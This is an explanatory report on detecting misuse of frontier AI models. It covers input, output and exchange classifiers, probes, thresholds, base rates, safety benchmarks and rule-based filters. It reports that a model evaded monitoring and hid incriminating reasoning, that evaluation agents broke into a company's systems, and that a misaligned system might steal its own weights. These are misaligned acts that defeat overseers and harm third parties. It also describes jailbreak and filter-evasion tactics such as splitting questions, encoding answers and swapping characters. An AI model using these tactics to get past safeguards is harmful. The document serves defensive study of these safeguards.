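# Detecting and stopping misuse of frontier AI: content filters, prompted classifiers and trained classifiers

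## What detection and intervention systems do

Companies that run large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, automatically check how people use those models. A detector scores a piece of use, such as a question, an answer or one customer's activity over a month, for how likely it is to be harmful or to break the company's rules. The detector can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as a second language model. If the score is high enough, the system may block the answer, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or only log it.

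The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, published *Frontier Mitigations* in June 2025. The report sorts the protective measures around advanced models into five families. Detectors belong to "detection and intervention", which the report defines as approaches that "rely on automated methods to detect model usage" that may lead to undesired behaviour, together with responses in proportion to the concern. This family also includes human review of flagged conversations, so "automated" describes only the first pass. Capability limitation means keeping dangerous knowledge or abilities out of the model, for instance by filtering its training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to decline harmful requests and to keep to its intended goals when it works on its own. Access control covers who may use the model,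 which of its abilities they get and what outside systems it can reach. Ecosystem support helps people outside the company, for example by sharing information about threats with governments.

Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, which is difficult when that knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Research on pathogens helps people design vaccines but could also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen, and the skill of finding software vulnerabilities can be used to patch or exploit them. The Forum judges that removing all dual-use knowledge would severely damage the model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. A user can also paste some of the missing knowledge into the conversation. The problem is most acute for CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and cyberattacks, the two kinds of misuse on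 which developers concentrate their strongest safeguards.

### Why a model that refuses still needs a detector

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests. They show the model examples of good refusals, then adjust it further using human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better. This works well against plain requests, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that the training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place. Anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. Others may try a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past the safeguards, perhaps by rephrasing the request, splitting it into steps or burying it in some other context.

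How much a detector adds depends on how well the model refuses without one. A team at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested jailbreaks that they had held out from the training of their detectors. The model alone refused 14% of them; with detectors on its input and output, the system refused over 95%. Refusal training has improved a good deal since then. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. (These are different tests of different models, so nobody should read 14, 59 and 91.5 as one series.)

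Even at 91.5%, an attacker who keeps trying can get through. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, twenty attempts would have about a five-in-six chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent and the test prompts were chosen to be hard, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows why OpenAI runs detectors in addition to relying on Astra's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its jailbreak tests cover only the main model, which is one layer of the defence.

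A separate detector is also easier to maintain. Sharma and colleagues wrote rules in ordinary language for which content their detectors should allow and which they should block. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit those rules, generate new training examples from them and retrain the detector. Making the model itself refuse more is known to make it decline legitimate requests too, such as medical questions. Detectors also raise false alarms, but a developer can adjust them without changing how the model writes or reasons.

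Two mechanisms that fail for different reasons are also safer than one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) argues for layers of imperfect guardrails whose failures are uncorrelated. If the same way of disguising a request fools both the model and the detector, the second layer adds much less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

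Designers of these systems worry most about universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. They reason that a non-expert trying to carry out a complicated scientific process would need more than a jailbreak that works on one question. The person cannot check the answers, so the answers have to be reliable. The process has many steps, so the jailbreak has to keep working from one question to the next. The person also needs instructions rather than general knowledge.

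A system with a detector can still be vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards by trying to break them, and by its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to break the biology safeguards rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart, after several companies had added further layers of safeguards.

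### One request, four stages

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot for help purifying a restricted chemical and presents the question as dialogue for a novel. The detection and intervention system handles the request in four stages.

The system first collects a signal, which is whatever the detector will read, in this case the text of the request. The detector then turns the signal into a score, usually an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. Suppose the novel makes the request look fairly innocent and the score is 0.2. The system compares the score with a threshold that the developer set in advance, say 0.6. Since 0.2 is lower, the system does not intervene and the model begins to write.

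Many systems go on checking while the answer appears, a practice called streaming classification. The signal now consists of the request and the first sentences of the answer, and the detector scores it again and again as the text grows: 0.25, 0.4, then 0.7 once the "dialogue" turns into laboratory instructions. That crosses the threshold, and the fourth stage, the action, follows. In this case the system cuts the answer off; it could also have sent the exchange to a more careful detector or a human reviewer. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

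A detector gives a signal $x$ a score $s(x)$ and fires when $s(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. A streaming detector fires at the first position $t$ in the text at which $s(x_{1:t}) \geq \tau$, where $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to that point. The user has already seen the text before $t$, so a useful detector has to anticipate how the answer will continue. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict from a partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful.

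Developers have to choose the threshold. A lower one catches more harm but also interrupts more innocent people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, uses the threshold at which the detector would refuse a tolerable share, 0.1%, of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

It helps to distinguish the stages because each can fail independently. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming (paid attempts to defeat the safeguards), one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The detector had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error at the action stage let users receive up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments a model generates) after the flag.

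### What a detector can read

The choice of signal limits what a detector can find, because training cannot help it identify evidence that its input does not contain.

Blocking a harmful request before the model responds prevents it from producing any harmful text. But the attacker writes the request and can disguise it. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long, otherwise ordinary document and left the model to put them together. A detector that reads only the input can miss such a question because each piece is harmless on its own.

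Reading the response avoids much of this problem, because a disguised question still tends to produce a recognisable answer. Attackers adapted by having the model disguise the answer too, replacing sensitive names with innocuous ones. Some of these disguises are easy to spot, but others make no sense without the request that set up the code, which a detector that reads only the output does not have.

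An exchange classifier reads the input and output together. Cunningham and colleagues compared one with an earlier pair of separate input and output detectors by counting how often red-teamers found a serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is roughly half the rate for about 50% more computing. A rate based on two events is uncertain, and the exchange classifier used a larger model to judge the answers than the old output detector did, so size may explain some of the improvement. The case for reading both together is still convincing, because someone who hides a message in a code has to explain the code somewhere, and the exchange classifier reads that explanation.

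Hiding from a detector can also make the model's answers worse. When the same team made Claude Opus 4 answer graduate-level science questions under two attacks of this general type, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. A detector that forces attackers to use elaborate disguises therefore reduces the quality of the answers they get, even when it misses the attack. But the gap between the two results suggests that a cleverer disguise might lower accuracy very little.

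All of these detectors can also be less capable than the model they guard. An attacker may be able to exchange messages with a capable model in a language or encoding that a smaller detector cannot interpret. AISI notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack in this case.

Some misuse is visible only across many messages, because a person can split a harmful project into questions that each seem ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a user who sends a large number of queries within an hour about increasingly specific ways of exploiting software. Checking an account's history reveals this pattern, and OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring covers for accounts it considers high-risk. Someone can escape this kind of monitoring by spreading the questions over several accounts. A security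 researcher's history can also look a lot like an attacker's, and the monitoring requires keeping records of what people ask, which many users would rather a company did not do.

Screening fine-tuning data is relevant only where a provider lets customers train their own version of a model. The examples are worth screening before training starts because a few dozen can remove a model's refusals. Screening gives little indication of how the finished model will behave, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests also comparing the model's safety before and after fine-tuning.

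The remaining two signals come from the process by which the model reaches its answer. The first is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which can expose a plan before the model acts on it. It is useful only as long as the written reasoning matches what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to.

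Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes text. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. It adds almost no computation and may detect a problem even when both the request and the response look harmless. In principle, a probe also helps with the encoding problem, because it uses activations from the same model that interpreted the encoded text. However, a probe generally needs retraining for each new version of the model, and it may miss examples unlike those it was trained on.

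None of these signals shows the user's purpose. A request to find a weak point in a piece of software reads the same whether the person owns the software or wants to break into it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, effective screening in cybersecurity often has to use other clues, such as who is asking and what the target is.

### Misuse and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is meant broadly and includes, for example, following a bias picked up in training as if by instinct. It excludes plain mistakes, so a system that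 overloads a power line because it had no information about overdue maintenance is not misaligned.

The same detectors can be used against both misuse and misalignment, but they look for evidence in different places. For misuse, they usually start with the request. For misalignment, the request may be innocent, so a detector has to look at the model's actions, reasoning or activations. The model carries out the actions and writes the reasoning itself. The response also differs, because suspending an account stops a malicious customer but not a model that misbehaves for everyone.

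In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was no malicious user whose account OpenAI could ban. For Astra, OpenAI now treats misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by the model as separate pathways. Some classifiers look for people trying to use the model for cyberattacks; others check the model's own reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised and can halt the task. The two dangers can overlap. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They would apply the defences for both dangers in that case.

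### Who can run a detector

A company that hosts its model on its own servers can run a detector on all traffic, because every request arrives through its app or its API (the interface other companies' software uses to reach the model). Customers cannot switch the detector off. The company also holds the account records, and only it can read the model's activations.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to use detectors with it. A business that builds a product on such a model has good reasons to add them, and can use ones that companies such as Meta and Google release for the purpose. Someone with harmful aims will leave them out. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from open-weight models and that users can disable any monitoring model that comes with them. The developer also cannot patch a weakness in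 copies that people have already downloaded.

The protection that detectors provide is temporary. The cost of building a model with a given ability has historically fallen quickly, so an ability now found only in models with detectors will probably appear later in a model without them. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are useful because they delay dangerous uses from becoming cheap and widespread, which gives governments and other defenders time to prepare.

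## How errors are counted: thresholds, base rates and test sets

A detector can err by flagging harmless material or by missing harmful material. Developers report these errors in half a dozen ways, and on some of these measures the same detector can score 96% or 0.02%, depending on how much of the material it screens is harmful.

### The measures

To measure a detector, a tester runs it on items that already have a correct label and sorts the results into four counts: harmful items on which it fired (true positives, $TP$), harmful items it missed (false negatives, $FN$), harmless items on which it fired (false positives, $FP$) and harmless items it left alone (true negatives, $TN$). The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

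$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{false negative rate}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad \text{flag rate}=\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$$

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. The flag rate is the share of all items that the detector flags, and a company can measure it without knowing which flagged items are harmful.

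Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, and a detector flags 950 of the harmful ones and 43 of the harmless ones. Its false positive rate is 4.3%, its recall 95%, its precision 95.7% and its F1 95.3%. If the tester adds another 99,000 harmless items of the same kind, the false positive rate and recall stay the same, because each is calculated from only one class of item. Precision falls to about 18%, because the detector now raises about 4,300 false alarms alongside the same 950 correct ones.

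Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a clear example from Google DeepMind. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and published the results under two settings, one of which penalised missed attacks five times as heavily as the other. These are the error rates for the type of probe they selected for further experiments:

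| | Misses penalised more | Misses penalised less |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Fires on harmless security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Misses short, plain attack requests | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Misses attacks that develop over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as a narrative | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The team trained each probe 100 times and kept the best run, so the two columns may not come from the same probe. Fewer false alarms came with many more missed attacks. A false-alarm rate or a miss rate therefore means little unless the other is reported at the same threshold.

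### When almost everything is harmless

The base rate, the share of traffic that is in fact harmful, matters enormously to precision. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a company handles one million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 95%. The ten is invented because nobody knows the real figure, since a company's count of harmful exchanges leaves out those its detectors missed. The table compares false positive rates of 0.05%, which is close to the share of production queries that Anthropic's latest published system refuses, and 4.3%, which *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives for the smaller of two openly released guard models.

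| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 4.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught (expected) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | about 500 | about 43,000 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| F1 on this traffic | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| F1 on a test set that is half harmful | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The two detectors are about two points of F1 apart on the balanced test set, but in deployment one raises 86 times as many false alarms as the other. A buyer who saw only the F1 scores might reasonably choose the cheaper one. F1 on a balanced benchmark doesn't show this difference because half the benchmark's items are harmful, while in the traffic assumed here only one exchange in 100,000 is. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a precision of 91.8% on its benchmarks, which is compatible with the 0.02% above.

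Raising the first detector's recall to 100% would only increase its precision from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make half of its alarms correct, the developer would have to reduce its false positive rate to about one in 105,000. A precision of 2% is acceptable if an alarm only sends the exchange to a second, more thorough detector, but indefensible if it closes the customer's account.

Ordinary test sets are also too small to measure false positive rates this low. At 0.05%, a thousand harmless items produce half a false alarm on average. A tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless items with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.05%.

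### Two ways of setting a threshold

One way to set a threshold is to cap the share of ordinary conversations the detector may interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues cap it at 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This method needs no labels or examples of attacks. It also makes comparisons between detectors fair, because when they all interrupt the same share of WildChat conversations, the one that misses fewer known attacks is better.

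The 0.1% is strictly a refusal rate rather than a false positive rate, because WildChat contains some harmful conversations, and researchers have searched it for real jailbreaks. The rate can also differ on a company's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, and the systems then refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries.

A developer can also set the threshold to limit missed attacks. The same team did this for a first-stage detector whose alarms only led to a second check. They chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming and accepted the extra false alarms.

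Google DeepMind's approach is to put a price on each kind of error and minimise the total. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold

$$\tau^{*}=\arg\min_{\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i(\tau)$ is the detector's error rate on one kind of data at threshold $\tau$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weight is 50 for firing on ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for firing on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The reasons are that attacks are very rare and that the team almost never wants to flag an ordinary user, while occasionally flagging a harmless security question is acceptable. (The paper has "true negatives are very rare", evidently a slip for attacks.)

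The weights seem to favour ordinary users heavily, but that impression changes once the base rate comes in. By the paper's own list of its data, the set on which the team chose thresholds contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the threshold depended on the 50 and the 5, and the 2 affected only the final test score. Now suppose that a missed attack costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$. The expected cost per exchange is

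$$\pi\,C_m\cdot\text{FNR}+(1-\pi)\,C_f\cdot\text{FPR},$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Weights of 50 and 5 give the false positive rate ten times the weight of the false negative rate, so $(1-\pi)C_f=10\,\pi\,C_m$. At a base rate of one in 100,000, $C_m$ comes to about 10,000 times $C_f$. Under that assumption, the formula treats one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 interrupted users. Someone who thinks a missed attack is worse than that should want a lower threshold.

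The team set the weights by judgement and revised them after seeing results. An earlier version gave false negatives a weight of 1, which led to few false positives but extremely high false negative rates.

The choice also affects which detector comes out ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that the team prompted to act as a classifier, fired on about 0.5% of ordinary traffic and 16.9% of hard negatives, and missed 11.5% of attacks, averaging over the test sets of each kind. Its weighted error is

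$$\frac{50\times0.5+5\times11.5+2\times16.9}{57}\approx2.04\%.$$

The selected probe scored 2.64%, so Flash had the lower error. With a weight of 1 for misses, the probe did better, scoring 0.88% to Flash's 1.32%, partly because the team could reset the probe's threshold to suit the new weights. Flash returns only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust. The detector with a weighted error of 2.04% missed more than one attack in nine, so that figure does not mean it was wrong 2% of the time.

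### Per query, per session, per token

Two developers can both report a false positive rate of 0.05% and mean different things, because the rate depends on what counts as one item. Cunningham and colleagues report their production figures per query, but their probe produces a new score at every token. One score above the probe's threshold sends the exchange to a second classifier, and the two scores combined then determine whether the system refuses. A user may care most about whether a whole working session passes without an interruption.

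If errors were independent, a detector with a false positive rate of $p$ per item would flag at least one of $n$ harmless items with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The same detector could then have a false positive rate of 0.0001% per token, 0.05% per 500-token response, and about 1% per session of twenty such responses.

Real errors are not independent, so this formula cannot be used to convert one published rate into another. Neighbouring tokens get similar scores, and false alarms tend to cluster on particular people. A microbiologist may trigger several in an afternoon, while most users never see one. Evaluators therefore have to count sessions to get a per-session rate.

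Input length can greatly change the false alarm rate even when the unit stays the same. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens, and a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high. The probe flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82.14% of ordinary prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a method for long inputs that could also accumulate false alarms, because it splits the input into overlapping windows and flags all of it if any window looks unsafe. A 10,000-token input takes about four windows. If each window had an independent 4.3% chance of a false alarm, the whole input would have a 16% chance.

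### The public test sets

Most published comparisons between detectors use a handful of public test sets. Four of them come up repeatedly, and each measures something different.

WildGuardTest comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), an Allen Institute for AI project that also released a guard model. The test set has 1,725 prompt-response pairs, with both parts written by language models. Some prompts are plain requests and others use jailbreak tactics. For each pair, three annotators judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the model refused.

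The annotators often disagreed. The team measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. The team used the majority answer as the label, then labeled the set with GPT-4 and rechecked the items where its labels differed from the annotators'. This check cannot find mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators both made.

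The three labels also cause a problem for a detector that gives one verdict on a whole exchange. If the model refuses a harmful request, the prompt is harmful but the response is not, so "unsafe" and "safe" are both defensible verdicts. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting safety checks to new policies, attributes many apparent errors on this test set to that mismatch rather than to wrong labels.

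*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 opening prompts, nearly all in English, that people sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. It labels 7.10% of them as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaks. These low rates make the set much more realistic than one balanced between harmful and harmless prompts. However, toxicity here mostly means offensive content, and a detector that is good at finding insults can still be useless at finding requests for nerve agents.

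Four researchers labelled the prompts, except for 4,668 that an existing toxicity detector, Perspective API, had given a very low score. The team recorded those as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic prompts. Lin and colleagues report results only for the prompts that people labelled, where the share of toxic prompts must be nearer 13%, so even their precision figures are based on a higher share of toxic prompts than the chatbot received. They also report that annotators agreed on 96.11% of a trial batch, but agreement would be high even by chance, since two people who each marked 7% of prompts as toxic at random would agree on about 87%.

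XSTest tests for false alarms using safe prompts that contain dangerous-looking words, paired with unsafe prompts. Rao and colleagues list ten categories of safe prompt, including homonyms, figurative language, historical events and questions about fictional characters' private lives. A typical example is a question about how to kill a Python process, a routine programming operation.

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared eleven defences against jailbreaks and found that refusals of safe prompts were consistently more common on XSTest than on ordinary questions from another data set. XSTest is designed to provoke such refusals, so a false positive rate measured on it does not show how often a detector will wrongly flag ordinary users' prompts. Developers can also train for XSTest. Rao and colleagues, for example, modelled some of their harmless training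 prompts on its ten categories.

WildJailbreak is a large collection of harmful and harmless requests, some plain and some disguised as jailbreaks. The disguises come from a procedure called WildTeaming, which uses OpenAI's moderation tool to find suspicious messages in two collections of real chats, uses GPT-4 to identify the tactics in them, and then applies random combinations of two to seven tactics to plain requests. The disguised harmless prompts are especially useful because a detector that has merely learned to recognise odd formatting will wrongly flag them. However, WildTeaming misses disguises that the moderation tool fails to detect.

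Rewriting a request can also change what it asks for, in which case a label carried over from the plain version is wrong. To guard against this in their rewritten attacks, Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer was at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original question.

### Wrong labels and narrow tests

Label problems are common enough to affect the results. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models from different companies relabel 32,460 items from nine safety data sets, including ToxicChat and the collection that includes WildGuardTest. The models did not agree on 12,327 items (38%), which then went to human annotators. Some of these disagreements were only about which of 15 categories an item belonged to, so the share of items on which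 the models disagreed about safe versus unsafe must be smaller.

*HaloGuard 1.0* re-examined 1,420 of its model's apparent errors and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 51.5% of them, including 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the false alarms. The prompts it considered wrongly labelled as harmful included requests for a plan for world domination and a joke about men. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

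Those examples are persuasive, but the 3.1% is not a neutral measurement. The developers judged each case by their own written rules and reviewed only items where their model and the label disagreed. Items that both got wrong still counted as successes, so the review could only improve the score. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another small guard model, also attributes a substantial share of that model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

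A more serious limit is that results on one test set may not hold on another. Mo and colleagues trained several guard models on seven of their nine sources and tested them on the remaining two, one of which was ToxicChat. One model, Qwen3Guard-8B, had an F1 of 91.3% on new items from the seven training sources and 36.9% on items from the other two. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%. Some of the drop in F1 probably comes from a lower share of harmful items in the new sources, but this cannot explain all of it, because the F1 of another model, LlamaGuard3-8B, fell only to 66.1% on the same items.

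Developers rely on private test sets for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind had cybersecurity experts write and label many of its prompts. These sets are much closer to the harm that the detectors are meant to stop. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their detectors' poor results, but outside researchers cannot check this because the test sets are private.

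## Rule-based filters and small text classifiers

The detectors that need the least compute don't use a large language model. They compare a text with a list, a pattern or a database, or they count its words. Most run on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that language models normally need, and the simplest take less than a millisecond.

### Keyword lists and patterns

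A keyword filter searches a text for every entry on a list and returns either a match or no match. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a built-in list of profanities, to which customers can add their own lists. The program agentgateway, which passes requests between a company's software and an AI model, can be set to skip all further analysis once a listed term appears.

A regular expression, or regex, describes a pattern instead of a fixed string. For example, "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" matches any American Social Security number. A regex always gives the same result for the same text, and anyone can read the rule to see why it matched.

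Lists and patterns ignore meaning, so a crime novelist and a poisoner who use the same words get the same result. They are also easy to avoid. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a regex filter placed in front of a small classifier. The filter looked for phrases typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) and for fragments of computer commands. It settled about 18% of the prompts in the main test. That share fell to about 4.5% when the researchers disguised the prompts by swapping letters for digits, misspelling words and inserting invisible characters. The filter caught only one of 3,196 attacks from five public collections.

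The filter also seems to have made the system worse. The small classifier had an F1 of 0.968 alone and 0.909 behind the filter. On the disguised prompts, where the patterns rarely matched, F1 hardly changed (0.948 against 0.942). If the filter's false alarms explain the whole drop in the main test, it blocked roughly 400 harmless prompts out of the 1,050 or so that it decided itself.

### Matching known material

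Hash matching finds copies of files that someone has already identified as illegal or dangerous. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files always give the same string. A service hashes each upload and looks for the result in a database that stores the hashes of known files but not the files themselves. Changing one pixel of an image changes an ordinary hash completely, so services that screen images often use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The system then measures how far apart two hashes are and counts them as a match if the distance is below a threshold.

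An exact hash match is almost never a false alarm, but hash matching cannot find material that is missing from the database. This is a serious limit for generative AI, because newly generated images and answers are not in the database. The case for adding a classifier is clearest for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI offers approved organisations a classifier that checks images for this material, and it tells customers never to send known or suspected examples to its ordinary moderation model.

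Malware scanners that match code against stored signatures have the same problem. According to *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), they work for well-understood threats but struggle with programs that are new, heavily disguised or able to change their own form.

Detecting known text can also help protect copyright. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists optional detectors for song lyrics, articles, recipes and code from public repositories. Microsoft describes these as classification models, so they may do more than look up hashes.

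### Checking generated code

Static analysis looks for flaws in a program without running it. Basic tools search for risky patterns in the code's text or in its syntax tree, which represents the program's structure. For example, a rule might flag any place where a program inserts a user's input directly into a database command. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two such tools, Bandit and Semgrep, and a more advanced one, CodeQL, that traces data from one function to another.

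Meta's CodeShield runs static analysis on code that a language model has just written. The first scan takes about 60 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, CodeShield runs a more thorough scan, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. It then returns a list of insecure patterns, which the application can use to block the code or warn the user. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's own evaluation, reports that CodeShield covers seven programming languages and over 50 types of weakness, and that 90% of scans end after the first stage.

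Meta's researchers measured the analyser's accuracy by labelling 50 model-written completions per language by hand. It had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, so it missed about one insecure completion in five. The completions came from test cases about insecure code, so precision will be lower in everyday programming if flaws are rarer there, for the base-rate reasons given earlier. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents CodeShield as part of a larger set of safeguards, acknowledges that CodeShield can miss flaws that depend on context.

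Other static analysers have done much worse. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free edition of Semgrep on four website plugins, each with a known vulnerability. Semgrep reported 19 issues but found none of the known vulnerabilities, while a language model found three of the four. The sample is tiny, and better rules might have found more. But *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* notes that most static analysers raise many false alarms, and that Semgrep's and CodeQL's verdicts on model-written code often differ from experts' verdicts.

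CodeShield is designed to find coding mistakes rather than malicious intent. It can protect a user who asks for a login page and gets an insecure one, but it adds little protection against someone who asks for malware, because well-written malware may contain no insecure patterns.

### Classifiers that count words

A small statistical classifier learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in harmful texts. It first turns each text into numbers, usually with a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its basic form, the weight of word $w$ in text $d$ is

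$$\text{tf}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)},$$

where $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of training texts and $\text{df}(w)$ is how many of them contain the word. A word that occurs in every training text gets a weight of zero, and a rare word gets a high one. A word that never occurred in training has no place in the calculation, so the classifier ignores it.

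The classifier then combines these numbers into a score. A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. LightGBM builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A random forest combines the votes of several hundred separate trees.

Majhi and colleagues compared three SVMs, LightGBM and a random forest with three neural models fine-tuned for the same task: Gemma-2B, a small Google language model; DeBERTa-v3; and Mamba-130M, which has a different internal design and is about a fifteenth of Gemma's size. They collected 43,523 prompts, 55% of them attacks, from nine public sources. For the "familiar" test, they mixed all nine sources and set aside 15% of the prompts for testing. For the "unfamiliar" test, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five, whose attacks have different phrasing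 and structure.

| | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Time per prompt | Estimated cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27.0% | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26.0% | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 97.5% | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 66.5% | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

On familiar prompts, LightGBM came within one point of Gemma's F1 at about a fifth of the cost. It was no faster, so the whole saving comes from using a CPU at about $0.20 an hour instead of a GPU at about $1. These costs are rough, because the team timed the detectors on its own hardware but applied the prices of smaller rented machines. It also processed one prompt at a time, and batching prompts would reduce the GPU's cost per prompt. The SVM is a better reason to use CPUs, because it was almost as accurate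 as LightGBM and about 14 times as fast.

On unfamiliar attacks, every CPU classifier had an F1 below 0.43. F1 is a poor guide here because 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.985. The share of attacks caught is a more useful measure. LightGBM caught about one in four, while Mamba caught nearly all of them but also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in the set.

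### Confident mistakes

A weak detector that needs little compute could still be useful if it passed uncertain cases to a better one. Majhi and colleagues built such a cascade, in which LightGBM scores each prompt from 0 to 1 and Mamba checks only those that score between 0.35 and 0.65. This works if LightGBM gives scores in that range to the attacks it would otherwise miss.

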